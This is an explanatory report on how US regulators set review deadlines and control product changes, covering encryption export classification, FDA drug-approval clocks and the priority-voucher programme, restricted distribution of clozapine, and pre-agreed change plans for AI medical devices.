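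The company can ship version 1.0 to a bank in Germany, one of the favoured countries, as soon as it has filed. It has to wait 30 days before shipping to a bank in Brazil or to a Brazilian public university, which counts as a less sensitive government customer. It needs a licence to sell the gateway to the Brazilian defence ministry.

Version 1.1 fixes some bugs, has a new name and contains a newer release of the same encryption software. The company needs no new request, because patches, upgrades and name changes are exempt, and so are updates to encryption components if the product is otherwise unchanged. The company can ship version 1.1 the same day to everyone who was eligible for version 1.0.

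For version 1.2, the company only lengthens the key from 128 to 256 bits. The company again needs no new review, but before exporting the new version it must email the bureau and Fort Meade a certificate with the old authorisation number, the new key length and a statement that nothing else about the encryption has changed.

Version 2.0 adds an encryption algorithm that the company designed itself. This changes the cryptographic functions, so the company files a new request. The German bank can receive the new version as soon as the company files, but the Brazilian bank must wait another 30 days. The company must also file a new request if it changes another technical characteristic that affects eligibility, such as encrypted throughput. If the first gateway had run at only 100 megabits per second, the company could have classified it itself, and would first have needed a review for a faster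 model running at 300.

The company can work all this out before it writes the code. These rules serve much the same purpose as a pre-agreed change plan, except that they are the same for everybody. They also rely on the company to be honest about whether a change is only a patch.

### Published thresholds and secret methods

Key length was for many years the main threshold. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work for an attacker who tries them all. Going from 40 to 56 bits multiplies that work by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. In 1996 a product with 40-bit keys could qualify for a seven-day review, while 56-bit keys required promises about key recovery. In 2000 mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits were no longer subject to the stricter encryption controls once the bureau had classified them.

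The current rules still include key-length thresholds, but these now rarely distinguish one product from another. The modern standard cipher, AES, uses keys of at least 128 bits, so almost any serious product exceeds the 80-bit threshold. For network equipment, the thresholds that matter now are based on capacity: 250 megabits per second for a private network, 10 for a satellite link, or 2,500 endpoints for an internet telephone system. They separate the equipment of a telephone company or a large organisation from that of a small office.

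The public can also read the questionnaire. In 2000 its questions covered every algorithm and key length, how the product processed data before and after encrypting it, and what prevented users from modifying the encryption. The current version, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 742*, also covers earlier classifications of the product. De Mooy notes that the reviewers at Fort Meade use secret methods to judge the answers. Disclosing these methods might reveal which kinds of encryption the NSA can break.

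This division works because most companies need to know only whether they have to file and how long they will wait, and they can work out both from published numbers. It works less well for a company on hold, which can't tell what worries the reviewers and so may not know how to change its product.

In January 2025 the bureau added a classification procedure for AI models. A developer can ask the bureau to confirm that its model is not controlled, on the grounds that training it took less computation than a model as capable as the best published one would need. This threshold rises whenever someone publishes a better model. In May 2025 the bureau said it would not enforce the wider rule behind the procedure, but the procedure was still in the regulations a year later. When the Commerce Department restricted AI models in June 2026, it used an export directive against one company.

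### Why the government let go

One explanation is that foreign supply and open source had made control pointless. Exporters can normally argue against a control by showing that foreign companies sell the same thing, but in 1996 President Clinton exempted encryption from these procedures. He said that exports might do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that the facts about foreign products were classified.

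By January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration was more receptive to companies, which had told it they were worried that the European Union would let encryption move freely among its members and some other countries. The bureau promised that if this happened, it would make sure American exporters were "not disadvantaged". It ended the 30-day wait for Europe that October, when the EU was liberalising its own rules. Reviewing had probably not become routine in those nine months, so competition is the better explanation for this step. The exemption for source code fits too, since reviewers could do nothing about code that people worldwide had already downloaded.

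The other explanation, that review had become routine, fits 2010 better. After ten years of 30-day reviews, officials presumably knew which products never caused trouble. They dropped the wait for those and kept it for a few categories, as one would expect if they were drawing on that experience. If foreign supply had been the only reason, they would have sorted products by whether foreigners sold them, but the bureau's stated criterion was national security concern. The evidence is indirect, because the rules don't record how many requests officials had held or refused.

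Neither explanation accounts for the remaining controls. Officials still require a review of high-capacity network equipment and code-breaking tools, although companies outside the United States also make them. Exporters of most of the listed products must also report every six months what they sold and, if known, to whom.

The government may have found the information more useful than the power to refuse a sale. An agency that intercepts foreign communications can use a description of a new gateway and the names of its foreign buyers even if the sale goes ahead. The NSA has no reason to confirm this, but the rules fit this explanation well, because they require a company to file but often let it ship a listed product the same day.

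## How deadlines work in drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works to two kinds of deadline, which differ in what happens if the agency does not act in time. A company that wants to test a new drug on people may start 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency objects. When the company later applies to sell the drug, the FDA sets a target date for its decision, usually six to twelve months after submission. If that date passes without a decision, the company has to keep waiting.

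### The 30-day clock for human trials

The application to test a drug on people is called an investigational new drug application, or IND. It takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, or sooner if the agency agrees, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011). FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* gives the same rule as of January 2025. The FDA tells the company in writing when it received the application, so the company knows when the 30 days end. Investigators may not give anyone the drug until the application takes effect.

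The review window for an investigational new drug application (IND) begins when the FDA receives it, whereas the 30 days for encryption exports begin only once the request is complete. FDA reviewers who think an IND is incomplete therefore have to impose a hold. The legal grounds for a hold include too little information to judge the risks, an unreasonable risk of illness or injury, and unqualified investigators.

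The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines a clinical hold as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already under way. A hold can cover all or only some of the studies under an IND, according to FDA's *IND Application Procedures*. For example, reviewers might allow a trial at low doses but not at high ones.

When the FDA was drafting these rules in the 1980s, one commenter wanted companies to have the right to talk to the reviewer before a hold took effect. Another wanted holds to wait until the company had exhausted its appeals, unless participants' safety or rights were at stake. The FDA's *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3* explains that the agency designed the procedure for reviewers who have "little time to decide". Under the final rules, officials first try to resolve the problem with the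 company, unless the danger is immediate and serious, but they don't have to wait for an appeal. A 30-day window with release as the default would be much riskier if an objection didn't take effect for another 60 days.

Once the FDA imposes a hold, a company can no longer go ahead just because the agency's deadline has passed. The FDA has committed to answering within 30 days of the company's complete response to the hold, but the company must wait for the agency's permission.

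Release by default is tolerable at this stage because the first trials of a drug usually involve a few dozen people, who have agreed to the risk and whose doctors watch them closely. An ethics board also has to approve the trial, and the FDA can stop it at any time. A volunteer can still suffer permanent harm, but a mistake affects far fewer people than it would after the drug went on sale.

### When silence approved medicines too

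Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA intervened. In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety data inadequate. She repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the end of 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. That October, Congress changed the law so that no new drug could go on sale until the FDA had approved it.

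Kelsey didn't know about the birth defects when she first objected. Her doubts weren't yet enough to refuse the application, but restarting the review clock allowed time for the evidence to emerge. Her case is the best argument for letting reviewers stop the clock, although a reviewer who was merely slow could have used the same power.

### The marketing clock, step by step

After automatic approvals ended in 1962, companies complained of long waits. Congress responded in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), under which companies pay fees and the FDA works towards target dates. The current targets are in the FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, often called the goals letter. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the review goes as follows.

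1. The FDA takes up to 60 days to check that the application isn't missing anything essential. If it is, the agency can refuse to file it, and the full review doesn't start.
2. If the application passes, the target for a standard review is ten months from the end of the filing check. For a priority review, which is for drugs that would be a significant improvement in treating a serious condition, it is six months.
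3. If the company sends in a major amendment during the review, such as a large new set of trial data, the FDA may move the target back by three months. It can do this once in each round of review.
4. The FDA either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter", which lists the problems that prevent approval. It meets its target either way.
5. A company that gets such a letter can fix the problems and resubmit. The new target is two months for small corrections and six months for anything larger.

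If a company applied on 1 January 2026, the filing check would end on 2 March. The target date would be 2 September for a priority review or 2 January 2027 for a standard one. If the company submitted a major amendment during a standard review, the FDA could move the target to 2 April 2027. If the company then received a complete response letter and took three months to fix a serious problem, then even with the FDA meeting every target, it would wait until about the start of 2028 for a decision.

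For a drug whose active ingredient the FDA has already approved, the ten- or six-month review period generally starts at submission. *FDA's New Priority Voucher Pilot Program Has Landed* (Tobolowsky, Butler and Livornese, 2025) therefore gives a range of 6 to 12 months.

The FDA aims to meet its target dates for 90 percent of applications, and no law requires it to meet the date in any particular case, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* noted in 2008. *Missed PDUFA Targets*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, finds that the agency has generally reached 90 percent since 2021. Its example of a miss is Stealth BioTherapeutics' drug for Barth syndrome, a rare genetic disease that weakens the heart and muscles. The FDA extended the drug's target date from January 2025 to April, missed the new date, and sent a complete response letter in May. The missed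 deadline did not give Stealth the right to sell the drug, which the FDA approved in September.

### How user fees pay for the reviews

A company pays the FDA more than $4 million to review an application that includes clinical data, whether or not the agency approves the drug. Companies also pay annual fees for drugs already on the market. The agency uses the money to hire reviewers and improve its systems. In a letter to the Senate reprinted in the Congressional Record (2022), the administration described the fees as resources for meeting the performance goals.

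The FDA keeps its fees when it misses a target, but the law authorizing them expires every five years, which puts pressure on the agency to meet its targets. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates the next set of goals with the industry and consults patients, doctors and others. It then asks Congress to extend the fees. The FDA also reports to Congress on how often it has met the existing goals, and if it kept missing them, it would have a hard time at the next renewal. The current agreement expires in September 2027. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Proposes PDUFA VIII and GDUFA IV Changes*, the agency had published a proposal for 2028 to 2032 by August 2026 but had not yet sent the final version to Congress.

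One objection is that companies pay for their own regulator and help decide how fast it works. The fee doesn't depend on whether the drug is approved, which removes the most direct conflict of interest. But companies can still bargain for speed, and patients who might be harmed by a hasty approval have less influence in the negotiation.

The fees and targets together seem to have sped up reviews. KFF Health News, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The article credited the schedule, but the FDA was also hiring people with the new money, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the deadlines. Deadlines alone would probably have achieved little if the delay came from a lack of reviewers.

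The FDA has recently had the same deadlines but fewer people to meet them. *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026) reported that by January 2026, a fifth of the drug centre's staff had left within a year. In November the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). Gibson Dunn mentions worries that the agency will start missing more targets. It might instead keep meeting them with less thorough reviews, which would be much harder to detect from outside.

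### Do deadlines change decisions?

The best-known evidence that they do is *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, a 2008 paper by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They studied new molecular entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient that the FDA had not approved before.

One study found that after the user-fee law took effect, approvals bunched up in the weeks just before the deadlines. It then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time, and counted the problems that appeared later.

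| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn from the market for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that the odds of a withdrawal were five and a half times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. The confidence intervals are very wide because companies withdraw few drugs for safety reasons, so the first result is compatible with anything from a modest increase in the odds to a very large one.

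The FDA disputed the findings in a letter to the journal that July. Its staff had checked the data against the agency's records and found errors. When they repeated the analysis with the agency's data, they found no significant link between approval near a deadline and later safety problems. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and published a new analysis, but they stood by their main conclusion. The odds ratios in the table are therefore best read as the original, disputed findings, not as current estimates.

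A more basic difficulty, which better data wouldn't remove, is that reviewers may approve the easy drugs early and still be arguing about the risky ones when the deadline approaches. Those drugs would cause more trouble later even if nobody had hurried. But if this were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should do at least as badly, since reviewers presumably found those hardest. KFF Health News summarises the 2008 finding as the opposite, that drugs given additional time and scrutiny had fewer problems.

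In 2012, Carpenter and different colleagues published *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested this was because the deadline cuts short discussion at the end of the review. The paper supports the earlier study but isn't independent of it, since Carpenter led both and they cover many of the same drugs.

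*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li, examines informal deadlines, such as the end of a month or the days before a major holiday. Drug approvals in several countries surge at these times, and the drugs approved then are associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. There is no obvious reason why riskier drugs would be ready for approval just before Christmas, so the objection about difficult cases is weaker here.

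A fourth study is often cited in this debate but is weaker evidence about deadlines. It found that drugs the FDA approved through expedited programmes between 1997 and 2014 had a 38 percent higher rate of safety-related label changes than drugs that went through standard review. CSPI (2026), a consumer group, cites this as a warning about fast reviews. But these programmes are mostly for serious diseases, and companies often enter them with smaller or shorter trials, so the extra label changes may reflect limited evidence at approval rather than the speed of the review.

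It is well established that approvals bunch before deadlines. Some of these approvals are probably worse as a result, since two quite different methods support that conclusion, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much worse. The result is more striking because FDA reviewers can also meet a deadline without approving the drug, by sending a complete response letter. Reviewers who had to either approve or miss the deadline would be under more pressure.

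### A review in one to two months

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, which aims to cut the time the agency takes to decide on selected drugs to one to two months. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists five priorities that can qualify a drug: a public health crisis, an innovative breakthrough, a large unmet medical need, domestic manufacturing and affordability. Companies can't sell these vouchers to each other, although they can sell some of the FDA's older priority vouchers.

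The one to two months cover only part of the review. According to FDA's *FAQs*, a company must submit its manufacturing data and draft labelling at least 60 days before the complete application, or 120 days if inspectors may need to go abroad. The one to two months begin after a shortened filing check of the complete application. With a 60-day lead and a two-week filing check, the whole process takes about three and a half to four and a half months, still far less than the usual eight to twelve. Much of the time saved comes from starting the review while the company is still finishing its application, which is safer than asking reviewers to read faster.

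Perrone reports that Eli Lilly executives expected a decision on the company's obesity pill within two months, which left no time for the standard 60-day filing check. Lilly asked for a one-week check, and the two sides settled on two weeks. One person involved said that important chemistry data seemed to be missing, and that a senior official told the reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound.

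It is also unclear how much the reviewers' judgement counted. The FDA says that a council of senior officials makes a non-binding recommendation and the usual centre decides. But Perrone's sources said in January 2026 that a committee of agency leaders voted on approval and staff reviewers had no vote. Two senior officials had declined to sign approvals under the programme because they doubted its legality.

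### What the vouchers achieved

By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them eight months or more ahead of the usual schedule (McGovern 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, citing Reuters). It had rejected one and had not yet decided on the other nine. The FDA's own page listed 11 approvals up to 19 October.

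The FDA hasn't published the time from complete application to decision for each drug, which would settle whether it kept its promise. CSPI instead counted the days from the announcement of each voucher to approval. The first seven approvals averaged 102 days, ranging from 3 to 189, and only two took less than two months. Adding the four later approvals listed on the FDA's page raises the average to about 166 days.

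This measure can make a review look faster or slower than it was. The drug that took three days, a cancer treatment, must already have been nearly through its review when it got the voucher. A drug that took a year may have spent most of that time waiting for its manufacturer to apply. FDA staff told Perrone that they had picked some of the early drugs because they would be quick to review, so even a good average would be weak evidence of how the method would work for ordinary drugs.

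The difficult cases took longer. In January 2026 the FDA delayed decisions on two drugs, partly over safety concerns that included a patient's death, and postponed two others by weeks or more, according to Reuters reports relayed by Perrone and Win Country. A government spokesman said review divisions could adjust their timelines. One of the drugs, Disc Medicine's bitopertin for the blood disorder porphyria, was rejected in a complete response letter after about four months. BioSpace's *Disc's FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner's Vouchers* points out that the rejection relied on information the agency already had when it awarded the voucher.

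These delays are to the agency's credit, since the reviewers couldn't have met the target responsibly. They were able to miss it because a missed target has no legal effect on the application. If a drug had gone on sale automatically after two months, the reviewers would have had to refuse it or let it through.

### The objections, and the end of the programme

Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, told Perrone that a full review in one to two months had no scientific precedent and that the FDA lacked the resources for it. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup* also warns that concentrating experts on a few favoured applications could slow the others and leaves the experts less time to look into odd results. CSPI cites press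 reports that the FDA's dermatology division had to work exclusively on bitopertin for a time and still needed more time.

Other critics are more concerned with who got the vouchers. CSPI counted ten of the 22 going to drugs from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House, and found no stated reason for 13 of the awards. A pricing deal isn't proof of favouritism, since affordability was one of the official criteria. But the criteria are vague and few reasons were published, so outsiders can't reliably tell a public health decision from a political reward. Public Citizen adds that Congress created the FDA's other priority review programmes but never authorised this one.

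*FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026) quotes Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, calling the programme "the worst of both worlds". She saw a serious risk of political influence and perhaps little benefit, since many of the drugs might have qualified for another fast route anyway. By CSPI's count, at least nine of the 22 drugs were already on such a route. CSPI also cites a report that Sanofi asked to withdraw its diabetes drug from the programme after a political appointee interfered in the review.

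Dan Troy, a former chief lawyer at the FDA, thought the commissioner had the legal power to reorganise reviews in this way, but predicted that a programme without a basis in law might not last. Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. In November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme, and that leaders had told companies it would keep applications open but not advance them. The health department disputes this and says the pilot is ongoing. Liu (2026) reports in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency also appears to have stopped publishing complete response letters, which would make it harder to find out why the FDA had not approved a drug.

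Career scientists are again setting the timetable for the nine remaining drugs. One of these drugs is a psilocybin treatment for depression from Compass Pathways, which finished submitting its application in early November. The company has a voucher for a review of one to two months, but it has no right to a decision by any particular date.

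## Staged access to medicines and control of later changes

A few patients get a new medicine years before the FDA approves it, either in clinical trials or because they have no other treatment left. The FDA approves some medicines on early evidence that the company must later confirm, and it restricts others, even after approval, to trained prescribers and registered patients. Companies will later want to change their approved products, and the FDA has to decide which changes need another review.

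### Trial phases

A phase 1 trial usually enrolls 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, based on evidence from laboratory and animal tests. Researchers give the first participants a low dose and raise it in steps. Phase 2 enrolls up to several hundred patients with the disease to find out whether the drug seems to work and at what dose. Phase 3 enrolls several hundred to several thousand patients and usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

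The company decides when to move to the next phase. Once its application to test the drug is in effect, it can start another trial as soon as it has sent the FDA the plan and an ethics board has approved it, without another 30-day wait. Most companies still meet the agency before phase 3, because a large trial that measures the wrong thing wastes a lot of money. The FDA can block or suspend a trial with a clinical hold. In phases 2 and 3, it can do this even if the trial is safe, when the design clearly can't achieve the trial's aims.

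Larger trials reveal rarer harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one case among *n* patients is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 6 percent in a trial of 60 people and 95 percent in a trial of 3,000. If it affects one in 10,000, the larger trial has a 26 percent chance of including a case. Some dangers will therefore appear only after the drug is on sale, however carefully the FDA reviews it.

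### Expanded access

Under expanded access, patients take an unapproved drug as treatment, outside a trial. They must have a serious or immediately life-threatening disease and no satisfactory alternative. The possible benefit must justify the risk, and providing the drug must not interfere with its trials. This last condition protects future patients, because few people would join a trial with a one-in-two chance of a placebo if they could get the drug by asking for it.

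The FDA asks for more evidence as the number of patients grows. For a single patient, the doctor must judge that the drug is probably no more dangerous than the disease. For widespread use, the company must be seeking approval and have completed or be running a trial to support its application. If the disease is serious but not immediately life-threatening, the agency normally expects phase 3 results or very persuasive phase 2 results.

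Requests follow the same 30-day rule as applications to start trials. In an emergency, an official can give permission by telephone, and the doctor sends the paperwork within 15 working days. The FDA can't make a company supply the drug, and companies sometimes refuse because they have too little of it. Since 2018, a separate "right to try" law has let some patients take drugs that have completed phase 1. These patients don't have to ask the agency, but they still need the company's consent.

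The FDA can put expanded access on hold for the same kinds of reasons it can put a clinical trial on hold. Otherwise, expanded access usually ends when the drug is approved or the company stops developing it.

### Accelerated approval

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, for drugs that treat serious conditions and appear to offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company has to show only that the drug improves a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. Any doctor may then prescribe the drug, but the company must run a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, the drug gets regular approval. If it fails, or the company doesn't pursue it diligently, the FDA can withdraw its approval.

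Withdrawing an approved drug can take years. The FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial, published in 2019, showed no benefit. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, the company contested it, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023. A company has little reason to hurry a trial that could end sales of its drug, and patients are harder to recruit when they can get the drug by prescription. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and gives it a faster procedure for withdrawal.

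### Restricted distribution and the case of clozapine

Some drugs are effective but too dangerous to sell with only a warning on the label. Since 2007 the FDA has been able to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for them. A REMS ranges from little more than a leaflet for patients to controls on who may prescribe, dispense and receive the drug.

Clozapine had a strict Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). The Medical Letter (2025) describes the drug as generally considered the most effective for schizophrenia, and better than other antipsychotics at reducing the risk of suicide. But it can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells called neutrophils, which leaves patients vulnerable to fatal infections. The FDA approved clozapine in 1989 and set up the REMS in 2015.

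1. The prescriber studied the training material, passed a test and enrolled. This was the prescriber's certification.
2. The pharmacy appointed a representative, who did the same on its behalf and trained the staff. Pharmacies had to enrol before they could order clozapine from wholesalers.
3. The prescriber enrolled the patient and ordered a first blood test. Most patients needed at least 1,500 neutrophils per microlitre of blood to start treatment.
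4. The patient had a blood test every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and every month after that. The results went into a database that pharmacists could see, as HealthDay's *FDA Makes Access to Clozapine Easier for Patients With Schizophrenia* (2025) explains.
5. The pharmacist checked the patient's enrolment and blood count before handing over the tablets.
6. If the count fell below 1,000, the prescriber normally interrupted treatment. Below 500, the patient normally had to stop for good.

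A patient needed about 39 blood tests in the first year and 12 a year after that. Access widened the longer a patient went without problems, which matches the risk, since severe neutropenia is most common in the first 18 weeks. But a patient who missed a test could lose the drug, and people with severe schizophrenia are among the most likely to miss one. When the programme changed its systems in November 2021, doctors and pharmacists had so much difficulty getting through that the FDA temporarily let pharmacies dispense without the required authorisation.

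The FDA ended the restriction on clozapine in two steps. On 24 February 2025, it stopped expecting anyone to take part in the programme, according to its *Information on Clozapine* (2025). It also told the manufacturers to eliminate the programme, as Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025) reported. The formal removal took effect on 13 June, but patients did not have to wait the nearly four months until then.

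The FDA (2025) said it had re-examined whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether health professionals understood it better, and how far they actually monitored patients' blood. It reviewed the literature and its database of reported side effects, and worked on further studies with Brigham and Women's Hospital, the Department of Veterans Affairs and its own Sentinel monitoring system. Together the studies covered 20 years of data. In November 2024 two advisory committees discussed the results and concluded that the mandatory training and reporting of blood counts were no longer necessary. Patients and carers told them that the programme sometimes interfered with treatment.

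The FDA removed the requirement after deciding that prescribers now knew enough to order the blood tests without being forced to. The drug had not become safer. The FDA found that the risk falls after the first months but never reaches zero, and it still recommends the same tests. Its judgment about prescribers is plausible, but its announcement gives no figure for how many patients were being tested. Such a figure would be hard to interpret, because for most of the time the requirement was in force, pharmacies were supposed to refuse the drug to patients without a test. Only data from after the removal can show how many doctors keep testing voluntarily.

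The American Society of Clinical Psychopharmacology notes that pharmacies can now dispense clozapine without knowing the patient's blood count, and that prescribers can decide on monitoring based on each patient's welfare. A doctor might reasonably continue treatment for someone who has taken the drug safely for ten years and refuses blood tests. Under the REMS, the pharmacist might have had to refuse to dispense the drug to that patient.

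### Four tiers of change

When the manufacturer of an approved medicine wants to replace a machine, change a supplier or reword the label, the FDA sorts the change by how much harm it could do. If every change needed a full review, the agency would have little time for new drugs, and companies would put off improvements. FDA's *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application* (2004) set the modern rules to carry out a 1997 law. The version in force in August 2026, in eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, has four tiers.

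| Tier | Potential for harm | When the company may ship | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Substantial | After the FDA approves the change | New formula, new sterilisation method |
| 30-day notice | Moderate | 30 days after the FDA receives the notice, unless it objects | For a protein drug, equipment of a new design that leaves the process unchanged |
| Immediate notice | Moderate, in categories the FDA has designated | When the FDA receives the notice | Additional quality test, stronger warning |
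| Annual report | Minimal | At once | Replacement machine of the same design, removal of a colouring |

The company chooses the tier, so this is a form of self-classification. In the 30-day tier, the FDA can correct the choice by telling the company within the 30 days that the change needs prior approval. If the FDA instead tells the company within that time that information is missing, the company must wait until it has supplied it.

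Reviewers can go on judging the change itself after the deadline, while the altered product is on sale. If they eventually reject the change, the FDA may order the company to stop distributing the product. The extra time makes the deadline easy to meet, as with food exports to Cuba. The annual-report tier has no such check, so the agency may not hear of a misclassified change for up to a year, much as with encryption products.

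A company may usually strengthen a warning on a drug's label, or delete a misleading claim of effectiveness, as soon as the FDA receives notice of the change. It needs the FDA's approval before it weakens a warning, or before it strengthens one in a way that alters the summary at the top of the label.

A company can also ask the FDA to approve a protocol for a type of manufacturing change. The protocol specifies the tests the company will run and the results the product must achieve. If the FDA approves it, later changes of that type may move to a lighter tier that requires less notice, because the company has already agreed how to show that they do no harm.

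### Pre-agreed change plans for AI devices

The FDA has taken this idea further for medical devices that use AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same, whereas developers expect to keep changing AI software. In 2019 the FDA proposed a "predetermined change control plan", its name for a pre-agreed change plan. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. An official pointed out in an FDA webinar that the law covers devices of every type, and the agency has published separate draft guidance for devices in general, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*.

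FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the detailed advice for AI devices. The agency reissued it in August 2025, and that version is current. The plan still has the same three parts.

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, how it should affect performance and how often the company expects to make it. It also says whether software or people will put the change into effect, and whether every customer will get the same version.
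2. The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the algorithm, test it and deliver the update. It sets the pass marks in advance, and the company promises to record any unresolved failure and not to release that change.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own and of all of them together.

The company submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The FDA accepts plans only in types of submission on which it makes an affirmative decision, so a plan can't be authorised just because the agency didn't respond. This is sensible when one decision covers years of future versions.

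Suitable changes include better accuracy from retraining on new data, compatibility with another make of scanner, or better performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. The device has to keep its intended use, and the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not permit unrestricted autonomous learning or model replacement. Most changes to the plan itself need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A company that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, which the FDA can have seized.

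Few companies have used these plans. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4 percent, had a plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). In 72 percent of cases, public documents covered all four elements the researchers looked for, including how the company would notify users. The researchers call the low use a possible missed opportunity and attribute it to "unidentified barriers". One barrier may be that a company has to know years ahead what it will want to change. The guidance was also only a draft until December 2024, so many of these companies applied before it was final.

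At least one company has updated a device in this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a new version of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The retrained version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, on data from patients whose scans the developers had not used in training. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups.

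### An algorithm retrained every quarter

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. Suppose the original version detects 90 percent of these episodes and gives 20 false alarms per 100 patient-days. The company wants to retrain it every quarter to reduce the false alarms. Its plan allows a release only if the new version gives significantly fewer false alarms than the original and the share of episodes it detects is convincingly above 88 percent.

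A formula defines "convincingly". If the new version detects a share *p* of the *n* episodes in the test data, the company calculates *p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), roughly the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval. The result must be above 0.88.

In the first quarter, the new version detects 90 percent of 1,000 episodes and gives 16 false alarms per 100 patient-days, a significant improvement. The lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity is 88.1 percent, so the new version passes. The company updates the labelling, tells the hospitals and files its records, without sending the FDA a new application. With 500 test episodes, the lower end would have been 87.4 percent, and the same software would have failed.

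The second version detects 89 percent of 1,000 episodes. The lower end is 87.1 percent, so the company records the failure and hospitals keep the first update. Without a plan, the company would have had to apply to the FDA for each release. The agency usually aims to clear a device of this kind in 90 days, so the next version would be ready about when the last one was cleared.

The FDA recommends testing each update against both the original version and the one just before it, because small losses can add up. If each update only had to come within two percentage points of the previous version, four passing updates could lower sensitivity from 90 to 82 percent.

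Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly 88 percent has about a 2.5 percent chance of passing the sensitivity test. If the company tested 20 such versions over five years, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 percent. Few versions will be that close to the limit, but a plan that runs for years needs stricter tests than a single release.

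### When the plan did not foresee the change

In the FDA's example, one retrained version turns out to be able to predict that a patient will become unstable. The company wants to advertise this new ability, but it needs a new submission to do so because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

The example doesn't settle what happens if the company releases that version without claiming that it predicts anything. The alarm would sometimes sound while the patient still looked well. Nurses might learn to ignore it, or doctors might treat patients too early. The plan's test could count a correct prediction as a false alarm. A company that checks only the measures in its protocol may not notice that the product now does something different.

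Average results can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose the software's sensitivity drops from 90 to 60 percent for a group that accounts for 5 percent of episodes, but rises from 90 to 91.6 percent for everyone else. Overall sensitivity is still 90 percent. The Fibresolve update had to pass subgroup tests for this reason, but a company can only test the groups it thought to define.

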